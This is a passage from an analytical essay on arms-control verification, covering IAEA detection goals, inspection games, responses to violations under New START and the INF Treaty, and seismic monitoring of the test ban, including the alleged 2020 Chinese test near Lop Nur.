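Cochran's criticism of the detection times is more serious. The agency aims to detect within a month the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in seven to ten days. That conversion time is realistic, since Cochran estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even instant detection would leave only about ten days for the agency's staff to write a report, its Board of Governors to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments to apply pressure. Cochran also noted that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

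In the agency's defence, its conversion times are close to a worst case. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon, and they assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed with dummy materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. A state that had not finished these preparations would take longer, and the preparations might give it away. But inspectors cannot count on seeing them, and if the state has finished them, the one-month goal alone is enough to break the inequality.

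More frequent or less predictable inspections would help. If inspectors arrive on the first of every month, a state that removes metal on the second can have its parts ready by the twelfth, well before the next visit. If they instead arrive on random days, still about once every 30 days, the chance that they come within ten days of the removal is 1 − (29/30)^10, or 29 per cent. This is close to the 30 per cent that might deter. Raising the chance to 90 per cent would take random visits on about one day in five. The agency can make some of its routine inspections without notice, although the normal notice for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is at least 24 hours.

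### Inspection games

Random timing helps because the thief reacts to the inspection schedule. Game theorists have studied such problems as "inspection games" since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first work. In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain by breaking the rules, and each chooses the best response to the other's strategy.

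*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 is enough. The simplest arms control version of this model gives the same threshold as the earlier calculation for a would-be cheat.

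The models also account for the inspector's incentives. False alarms harm both sides. If a state were certain to comply, the inspector would do better to stop inspecting, but then the state would have a reason to cheat. Full compliance is therefore unstable as long as the inspector is free to stop. Avenhaus showed that it becomes stable if the inspector always inspects and credibly commits in advance to tests just sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable. This is a good argument for writing inspection rates into a treaty instead of leaving them to whichever government is in office. In games about timing, the best inspection dates depend heavily on whether the inspected state can see earlier inspections and learn from them.

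Both players must know what each outcome is worth to each side, and act on that knowledge. That is a reasonable assumption about fares and fines but, as SIPRI warned, not about treaty violations. Avenhaus similarly treated the Munich model as a source of concrete advice and the arms control model as a source of insight. Officials and political scientists have also complained that the games treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replied that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain or lose by cheating. That is a fair answer, because an analyst can consider a violation without predicting one.

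### When inspectors cannot get in

All these calculations assume that inspections take place. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) reported to its board that on 30 July 2025 it had reminded Iran of the agency's one-month goal for detecting the diversion of highly enriched uranium, and that a check was therefore already overdue.

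By November 2026 the delay had reached 17 months. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

The agency noticed the loss of access at once, and its glossary lists a refusal of access among the possible signs of diversion. But a refusal is weak evidence that uranium has been diverted, because a state might also keep inspectors out to protest against the bombing or to bargain. The agency has told its members that it cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, and the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) repeats this finding.

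T is uncertain too. The glossary's estimate of one to three weeks for uranium compounds assumes working plants, and the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. If Iran still has what it needs to make bomb parts, the time to respond after a diversion could be a few weeks. If it lost those facilities, the time could be much longer. Inspectors cannot find out which is true without access.

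## Responding to a detected violation

Early detection gives a government time to respond, but it does not guarantee a response. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that the debate over inspection had neglected this problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating.

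Iklé took the argument further in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". A state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Governments therefore need to study how a violator might escape the penalty as well as how it might escape detection. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, people who remember the title usually take it for a rhetorical question. Iklé meant it literally, and examined possible reactions to see which ones a violator would fear.

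### What a violator has to fear

Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". Rallying world opinion also requires evidence of the violation that the public will accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts thought the United States had lost much of its credibility by 2001. Many allies had not believed the Reagan administration's charge that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to persuade critics that the plant had anything to do with weapons. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

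The injured country can also react politically, for example with economic sanctions. Iklé thought these would impress a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that they would be hard to keep up. The injured government usually has other business with the violator, and may not want to endanger it over an evasion that has already succeeded. The threat is most credible when sanctions do the sender little harm. In a treaty with many members, most may have no reason to accept any harm. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's.

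Some military responses only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side secretly builds 200 missiles, the other builds 200 too. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier notation, cheating brings a gain G if it stays hidden and a loss C if the other side discovers it, which happens with probability p. A response that restores the balance makes C zero, so the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G, which is positive unless detection is certain.

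Cheating has its own costs, such as building hidden factories. If those costs equal a tenth of the gain G, restoring the balance is enough to deter cheating once the probability of detection p exceeds 90 per cent. But Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification required only a response that denies the violator the benefit. A treaty could meet that definition and still leave a violator with an expected gain from cheating.

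Sometimes the injured country cannot restore the balance by building the same weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts pointed out that it was not going to rebuild its arsenal just because Russia had kept part of its own. It could only use protective equipment and other defences to make such weapons less useful.

Iklé put more faith in military measures that go beyond restoration. The injured country treats the violation as proof of hostile intent, abandons restraint and builds up its forces until the violator is worse off than before it cheated. But Iklé wrote that the injured country must show its readiness for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race. The violator knows that a government that signed a treaty partly to avoid both has reason to hesitate.

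### The ability to respond and the will

Let w be the chance that the injured government acts on a violation it has detected. If it does nothing, the violator keeps G, just as if the violation had gone undetected. The chance of punishment is therefore p × w, and cheating leaves the violator worse off on average only if C is larger than G × (1 − pw)/pw.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of a response (w) | Chance of punishment (pw) | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
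|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 33% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 9 |

A system that detects 90 per cent of violations, run by a government that responds to a third of those it detects, deters no better than one that detects 30 per cent and always leads to a response. Better sensors cannot raise the chance of punishment above w, the chance that the government responds to a detected violation. The values of w used here are invented, and nobody could measure w in advance, but a would-be violator has to guess at it.

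States that are able to enforce a treaty can still lack the will to do so. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four long disputes over German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's weapons after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme up to 2009. In three of them, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the rules than the enforcers cared about upholding them. The study suggests that this imbalance may matter more than anything else. Britain and France were tired of policing Germany by 1927, although the threat of occupation had been their most effective sanction. When Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935, they only protested.

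Krasnoyarsk is the closest thing to a test of Iklé's argument. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on missile defences, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because detection was almost certain. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk anyway. Koch and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders expected a response they could accept. They were wrong, since Reagan and then the first President Bush insisted for six years on complete dismantlement, and Gorbachev agreed to it in September 1989. American persistence clearly mattered, and so did the change of Soviet leader. Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime.

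The United States and Britain were determined to respond to Iraqi violations, but their evidence was bad. Saddam Hussein's government did commit a violation by obstructing inspectors for years, and its secrecy convinced the two governments that it still had large stocks of banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, they learned that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of these weapons, mostly soon after the 1991 war. A government that resolves to act on every alarm will deter more cheating but will also act on false alarms.

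All four cases involve violations, so they cannot show how often fear of a response prevents cheating. The study acknowledges this but notes that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. Its main advice is to work out the likely violations and the responses to them before signing, and never to draw a red line without being prepared to enforce it. Following this advice would raise the other side's estimate of w. But planning for violations is awkward for a government trying to persuade its legislature that the other side will comply, and Krasnoyarsk shows how easily planners can fail to anticipate the violation that actually occurs.

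### New START and the warheads in reserve

In 2010 the Obama administration made the ability to respond a central part of its case for New START. The Washington Times (2010) obtained part of a State Department report to Congress, dated 12 July, which called the benefits Russia might gain from cheating or breakout "questionable". According to the report, even successful cheating would have "little effect if any" on the American ability to retaliate after an attack. The United States could also "upload" its forces by putting stored warheads on missiles and bombers that are not fully loaded.

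Defense Secretary Robert Gates went further in a 30 July letter to Senator John Kerry, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Gates and the top military leadership had concluded that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating". If Russia tried, the Pentagon could put submarines and bombers on higher alert and arm them with extra warheads.

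The planned American force shows how large that reserve was. The force consisted of 420 Minuteman missiles with one warhead each, 240 Trident missiles on submarines, and 60 bombers that the treaty counted as one warhead each. Under the ceiling of 1,550, that left 1,070 warheads for the Tridents, or between four and five per missile. START had counted a Trident II as carrying eight, and a Minuteman III can carry three. Filling every missile would have added about 850 warheads on submarines and 840 in silos, more than doubling the force, if enough were in storage. Crews could load bombers fairly quickly, but they would have to bring submarines back to port and open silos one at a time.

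Submarines at sea made the reserve less urgent. Suppose Russia cheated enough to destroy every silo, every bomber and every submarine in port. If two-thirds of the submarines were at sea, about 700 warheads would survive. This is presumably what James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, meant when he told senators that "even large-scale cheating" would not affect submarines at sea or bombers on alert.

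Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, gave the Senate the administration's general rule that deterrence of cheating is strongest when the probability of detecting significant violations (p) is high, the benefits of cheating (G) are low and the potential costs (C) are high. The administration's case relied mainly on a low G. If Russia could gain almost nothing, the expense of cheating and the political damage from exposure would be enough to deter it, and the response would not need to be punitive. Officials said less about how likely Washington was to respond. Miller said that the United States would raise any suspicions in the treaty's joint commission, and that unresolved ones could lead to other action, which Miller did not specify.

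General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, agreed that cheating would matter little. Senator John McCain of Arizona then asked him, if cheating had no consequences, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton corrected himself, saying that cheating would have some effect but that the United States would detect "significant cheating". This did not answer McCain's objection, which Nitze had also made to SALT II in 1979.

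Gates had a better answer, which was that Russian cheating could endanger the treaty itself, later agreements and cooperation on other matters, all of which have value even if the nuclear balance holds. Chilton had also told senators that without the treaty the United States would rapidly lose insight into Russian forces and would have to plan its own at greater cost. A treaty can therefore be worth having even if no likely violation would be dangerous. But a government that argues this way is no longer relying on the military standard. If American forces can absorb any amount of cheating, the treaty meets that standard however poor the monitoring is. The Washington Times reported that a National Intelligence Estimate had raised questions about whether the United States could detect Russian cheating. Gottemoeller asked senators not to confuse intelligence agencies' confidence in their monitoring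 with the State Department's judgment that the treaty was verifiable.

### Lower numbers and looser limits

DeSutter, the former State Department official, argued that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, particularly without strong missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), by a group of the treaty's critics, made the same point and listed the checks negotiators had given up. American inspectors would no longer watch the gates of the factory that assembled Russia's mobile missiles. START had required each side to hand over telemetry from every flight test, but now each would share it from at most five a year. The notice required before a site inspection rose from nine hours to 24.

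The earlier comparison of ceilings showed that the critics were right about the direction of the effect, but at 1,550 warheads the effect matters mainly to those who think a numerical lead brings political power.

*New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010), written in May for the Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, had already argued that checks are justified only by the limits they help verify. START required telemetry because it capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, and factory monitors because it capped the number of mobile missiles in storage. New START dropped those limits, so it no longer needed those checks. Thielmann considered any further intelligence a welcome by-product, but not something negotiators could demand for its own sake.

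The new checks on the remaining limit were better in one way. START credited every missile of a type with the same number of warheads, whereas New START's inspectors compared the declared load of a particular missile with what they found on it. If Russia had 400 deployed missiles and put four extra warheads on 40 of them, it would add 160 warheads, or about a tenth of the ceiling. Ten inspections a year, each of one missile chosen at random, would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and a 96 per cent chance within three years. This calculation covers only missiles at declared bases and assumes that Russia could not correct a missile's load during the 24 hours' notice. A false declaration for one missile casts doubt on the rest, so DeSutter underrated the evidence in objecting that finding six warheads on one missile reveals nothing about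 the others.

Thielmann also noted that START's checks overlapped on purpose, so that inspectors could still monitor compliance if one failed. Removing the overlap makes it more likely that the checks will all fail together. As with the stages of a secret missile programme, even a small chance of this can outweigh everything gained from the individual checks. But Thielmann considered the cheating scenarios behind START implausible even in the Cold War, and if that is right, losing the overlap matters little.

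DeSutter also complained that the treaty left little to violate. A party eliminating a launcher had to make it "inoperable", a standard DeSutter thought a flat tyre would nearly meet. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. DeSutter therefore expected few Russian violations, and thought that cheating, even if discovered, would amount to bad manners.

Thielmann's rule can't settle this dispute, which was about whether the limits were good enough, because checks that fit loose limits will be loose. But some of the looseness made the American response possible. START restricted how many warheads a country could remove from a missile before it had to destroy the platform that releases them and fit a smaller one, which made it harder to put the warheads back. New START had no such rule, so the United States could upload in response to cheating, and Russia was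 equally free to prepare a breakout without breaking the treaty. By DeSutter's own test of how difficult it is to respond, this flexibility was an advantage, at least for whichever side could upload faster.

### No response needed, and none ready

The 2002 Moscow Treaty needed no planned response to violations. Rumsfeld saw no need for verification because the Bush administration had already decided how far to cut its arsenal and meant to do so whatever Russia did. If American force plans really were independent of Russia's, no Russian violation would have been militarily significant, and none would have needed to be detected in time to respond. This reasoning is consistent, and it takes the Obama administration's 2010 argument one step further.

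It held only as long as the plans were independent of Russia's, which a later government could change. It was also easier to accept while START's inspectors were still at work. The Heritage Foundation and Thielmann, who agreed on little else, both noted that START's checks had made up for the Moscow Treaty's lack of any. Thielmann wrote in May 2010 that each side's ability to monitor the other had been declining since START expired the previous December. Koch and colleagues warn against relaxing verification when relations improve, citing how sharply relations with Russia later worsened.

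The Russian missile that ended the INF Treaty shows how slow a response can be when nobody has prepared one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The United States raised it with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia had tested the cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. It denied for years that the missile broke the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended better defences against cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would have cancelled Russia's gain without copying its violation. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, and Washington announced a plan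 of diplomatic, economic and military measures only a year later. Early in 2017, shortly before becoming defense secretary, James Mattis had written that the violation would give Russia no "significant military advantage". Wolfsthal (2017), in *After Deployment*, a former Obama official's testimony to Congress, also doubted that the missile mattered much militarily but thought it mattered politically, and reported that European allies saw no legal basis for sanctions over a treaty they had not signed. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, 11 years after the first signs. It could then build such missiles itself, which restored equality in Iklé's sense, but Russia kept the missile.

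### After New START

Russia stopped sending notifications and suspended inspections under New START during its war in Ukraine, but the United States did not withdraw from the treaty in response. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* cited an estimate that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits by the time they lapsed on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the central limits for another year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally answered it.

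*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump then asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", while Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Lavrov thus announced in advance what would end Russian restraint, much as Koch and colleagues recommend, but Russia had lost its best means of checking whether the United States was keeping to the limits. Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so either side could add a few dozen unnoticed, and either could wrongly suspect the other of doing so.

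The reserve of warheads that reassured senators in 2010 has become a Russian grievance. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the United States wanting to use its upload capacity, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026). His account is self-interested, since Russia has upload capacity too. Liang reports that Gottemoeller warned senators in February that Russia could sprint ahead if both sides began uploading. But Gatilov is pointing to a real problem with the 2010 argument, because the capacity one side keeps to answer a breakout looks to the other like the capacity to carry one out.

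American officials have described what a successor to New START should cover. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that it must take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including new types and the short-range ones that New START left out, and must address the growth of China's arsenal. RFE/RL reported that DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". In these statements, officials did not say how large a violation a new treaty would have to reveal, or how soon.

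The wider scope would make the old standard harder to meet. Short-range weapons often use launchers that also fire conventional weapons, and their warheads usually sit in storage, so inspectors would have to count warheads in bunkers, which New START did not require. With China included, the United States would also have to judge whether its reserve could answer a violation by one rival while still deterring the other, so violations too small to matter in a two-country treaty might become significant.

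China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

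## The test ban and cheating that might never be seen

A ban on nuclear tests is the hardest case for the American standard, because some of the explosions it forbids are so small that people outside the test site may never notice them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of every size. It is not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which have all signed the treaty. Russia had also ratified it, but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

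Monitors may have years to find a hidden missile, but a nuclear test is over in less than a second, and if they miss it, the tester keeps the data for good. By Harold Brown's double-bind argument, missing a test is tolerable if every test too small to detect is also too small to matter. Supporters and opponents of a test ban have argued since the 1950s about whether that condition holds.

### Three inspections or seven

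The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

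Washington had asked for about 20 inspection visits a few years earlier. It lowered that number partly because new seismological research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes looked like explosions than Americans had assumed. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had hinted that two to four would be enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how better seismic instruments could make inspections more effective. Suppose that 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union might be explosions and that six of them are. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits find at least one test 24 per cent of the time, and seven visits find one 48 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent takes 22 visits. If better instruments cut the number of ambiguous tremors from 70 to 20, with all six tests still among them, three visits find at least one test 68 per cent of the time, more often than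 seven visits did before.

Seismologists could say how many tremors were ambiguous and could reduce that number, but they could not say whether a 24 per cent chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev or whether a 48 per cent chance would satisfy the Senate. Each visit also gave the inspectors a chance to spy, which gave Moscow a reason to prefer three visits to seven. The two governments had not agreed on inspection procedures or treaty language either, so compromising on five visits might not have produced a treaty.

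### How a tremor becomes a yield

Seismologists measure tremors by magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means ground motion ten times as strong. Treaty makers care about yield, the energy of an explosion in tonnes of TNT. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US National Academies, converts one to the other with a simple formula:

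magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

This formula applies to explosions in hard rock where seismic waves travel well. Where they travel poorly, 4.05 replaces 4.45, so the same explosion looks smaller.

A detection threshold needs a probability as well as a magnitude. In 2007 the main seismic stations of the International Monitoring System, the treaty's worldwide sensor network, had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a tremor of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa. By the formula, that is an explosion of about 90 tonnes. They had a 10 per cent chance of detecting magnitude 3.0, or about 35 tonnes. A government that wants to be 90 per cent sure of catching a test would therefore put the threshold at 90 tonnes, while a tester who wants to be 90 per cent sure of escaping detection would put it at 35 tonnes.

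Detecting a tremor is also easier than showing that it was an explosion. The Vienna-based organisation that runs the network says the smallest test the system can identify is about 500 tonnes (CTBTO, 2026). But *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2020 report by two specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who estimated that comparison with recordings of past tests could reveal new ones of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. In 2006, when the network was only partly built, it detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

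North Korea did not try to muffle that explosion. A tester can muffle an explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground chamber so that the surrounding rock shakes less. Liang reports that the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and that the factor in harder rock would be 20 to 40. The table multiplies the two thresholds by these factors.

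| | No muffling | Rock, factor of 20 | Rock, factor of 40 | Salt, factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester has a 90% chance of escaping | 35 tonnes | 700 tonnes | 1,400 tonnes | 2,450 tonnes |
| Monitors have a 90% chance of detection | 90 tonnes | 1,800 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes | 6,300 tonnes |

All eight figures describe the same instruments. A supporter of the treaty can say that nobody could confidently hide a test of more than 35 tonnes without elaborate preparation, while an opponent can say that monitors could not be confident of catching a test under 6,300 tonnes. Both claims are consistent with the figures, even though the second number is 180 times the first.

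The larger numbers are less reliable. The evidence on decoupling comes from a handful of experiments, mostly with chemical explosives, and the National Research Council found the effect hard to predict for tests of a kiloton or more and for tests outside salt. A careful tester would have to plan for the low end of the range. Leaking gas could also reveal a test, because at least half of tests near a kiloton or larger, even by experienced countries, may release xenon that distant sensors can detect.

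In 2002 a National Academies panel concluded that nobody could confidently hide a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons, assuming a complete monitoring network. A 2012 panel thought that a tester in Asia, Europe or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection down to 10 per cent. It considered both decoupling and hiding a test among mining blasts credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and below a few hundred tonnes at well-monitored places.

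The 2012 panel added that a tester with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection once has an 81 per cent chance of escaping twice and a 73 per cent chance of escaping three times. This again assumes that the outcomes of the tests are independent. If the tester reuses the same chamber, the rock and the distances to the monitoring stations stay the same, so a method that worked the first time will probably work again. The panel's better point is that some states might need only one test, for example to confirm that they have fixed a fault in a warhead.

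### What a small test is worth

Supporters of the treaty accept that some tests will escape detection. Their argument that this does not matter runs as follows:

1. A country that wants a new type of strategic weapon, outside the range of designs it has already tested, needs several tests of more than a kiloton before it can rely on the weapon.
2. Monitors would probably detect tests of that size, even muffled ones.
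3. Tests small enough to hide can teach an experienced country something, but they add little to the threat it already poses.
4. Hidden testing therefore cannot change the balance.

The National Research Council agreed with the first two steps of the argument for Russia and China, and for any newcomer trying to build a modern thermonuclear weapon. The argument does not apply to a basic fission bomb. A country with enough nuclear material and modest industry could build one without testing it, so no improvement in test monitoring would prevent this.

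Critics dispute the third step. According to Liang's summary, the 2012 panel found that tests below 100 tonnes help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help a country improve its designs for implosion weapons and prove that a compact one works. The smallest tests are hydronuclear, meaning that the chain reaction releases no more energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off. The panel thought these "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques" and granted that they could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal. The United States treats even the smallest of them as forbidden. On the critics' view, undetected tests would let Russia gradually gain confidence in its warheads while the United States gradually lost confidence in its own.

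In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, challenged anyone who thinks small tests are useless to ask the Russians and Chinese "what are they gaining out of these tests?", according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*. The question is reasonable if the tests took place, but the answer may differ from country to country. Soviet scientists carried out 85 to 90 hydronuclear experiments and relied on them in designing weapons. American scientists carried out 46 between 1958 and 1961 to make sure that weapons already in production would not explode by accident. The directors of the American laboratories told the panel that they would rather spend money on computer models and other experiments than on small tests. So Russia might gain from small tests without the United States losing much by abstaining.

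The panel's main reply to the critics was that experienced countries can already modify weapons within the range of their past tests without any new testing. It found no significant advantage in tests below one tonne. Experts still dispute whether extra confidence in existing designs counts as a change in the balance, and that dispute stems from the disagreement over doctrine.

We can roughly estimate the value of that confidence, though the percentages here are invented. If secret tests raised the reliability of 1,550 warheads from 90 to 95 per cent, the owner would gain as many working warheads as it would by hiding 86 extra ones at the old reliability. Those 86 warheads are about 6 per cent of the New START ceiling, an amount that may matter under one doctrine and not under the other.

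A second difficulty is that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. American specialists used "hydronuclear" for yields below 2 kilograms, while Russia's atomic energy ministry set the limit at 100 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, a former head of that ministry, described releases of less than a tonne as laboratory experiments and left them out of the Soviet list of tests. The State Department concluded in 2011 that all parties had understood the treaty to forbid any yield. If Russian scientists ever took a different view, even perfect evidence of a 50-kilogram release would lead to an argument about definitions, as coded telemetry did under SALT II.

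Negotiators could have set the limit at a yield that seismographs can check, such as one kiloton. But that would have made the most useful of the small tests legal, and the two sides would have quarrelled over explosions close to the limit, as they had when American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet tests in the 1980s. A limit of zero is easy to state and gives every country the same obligation, but monitors can never detect every explosion it bans.

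### The Senate's vote in 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Both sides had appealed to the verification standard. Defense Secretary William Cohen told senators that the United States would be able to detect testing on a scale that could undermine its deterrent. He was applying the old criterion of military significance, which did not require detecting tests too small to have that effect.

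Senator Richard Lugar, who had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, thought the United States could not reliably detect tests below a few kilotons, and that a country could hide larger ones in mines or underground cavities. He also objected that Russia and the United States disagreed about whether the treaty allowed hydronuclear tests. Lugar judged American monitoring by whether it could detect anything the treaty forbade, while Cohen judged it by whether it could detect tests that would hurt the United States. Because the treaty banned nuclear explosions of any size, these standards were bound to give different results.

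Cohen and Lugar disagreed less about the facts than the vote suggests. Cohen did not claim that monitors could see everything, and Lugar's figure of a few kilotons is not far from the 1 or 2 kilotons that the National Academies' panel arrived at in 2002. They disagreed more about what a rival could do with tests below that level, and senators without access to weapons data had little way to judge that.

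Many opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable for decades without testing them. A senator with that doubt would have voted against even a perfectly verifiable treaty, so the result does not show how many votes better seismographs would have changed.

The 2012 panel reported that monitoring had improved substantially and that the United States could maintain its arsenal without tests, as long as it paid for the necessary science. The Obama administration had announced that it would pursue ratification (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012), but the Senate never voted again.

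### A tremor near Lop Nur

The argument about small tests was largely hypothetical until February 2026. American officials had long suspected Russia of tests that produced a chain reaction. They repeated that charge in the April 2025 compliance report but did not mention Chinese testing there, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing.

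Eleven days later Yeaw gave some of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reported.

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) compares two statements that Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, made that month. On 6 February he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, far below the 500 tonnes at which it can identify a test, and that nobody could establish their cause from these data alone. The statements are compatible, but only the first sounds as if it clears China.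 NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found features consistent with either an explosion or a natural earthquake and could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

The magnitude alone leaves the yield very uncertain. By the formula, a magnitude of 2.75 in hard rock corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 20 tonnes. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, it corresponds to 400 to 800 tonnes, which matches DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". But the larger figure applies only if China muffled the explosion, and no one can confirm that from the tremor alone. The United States may have other evidence. The National Research Council judged secret US sensors better than the international network but noted that secrecy can limit their use in diplomacy, and here outsiders can't check what those sensors may have recorded.

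Sceptics recalled a mistake from 1997, according to PISM (2026), a commentary from a Polish foreign policy institute. That August, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test near the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, but seismologists later showed that the tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea.

The CTBT allows on-site inspections to settle such cases, but only once it is in force. The National Research Council thought inspectors would very probably find evidence of a test above about 100 tonnes if they knew the location precisely and nobody obstructed them. Knowing the location would have been a problem in 2020, because the CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart and the treaty does not let an inspection area extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such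 inspections in Namibia, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

If China did conduct the test, the case does not fit the double bind neatly. Seismic stations abroad recorded a signal, but it was too weak to show what had caused it. The yield falls in the range where the Academies' panel expected an experienced country to learn something useful but not to gain a new class of strategic weapon. Such a test would not be militarily significant under the official standard. It would count under James Baker's criterion only as part of a pattern, which is difficult to prove when each event is this ambiguous.

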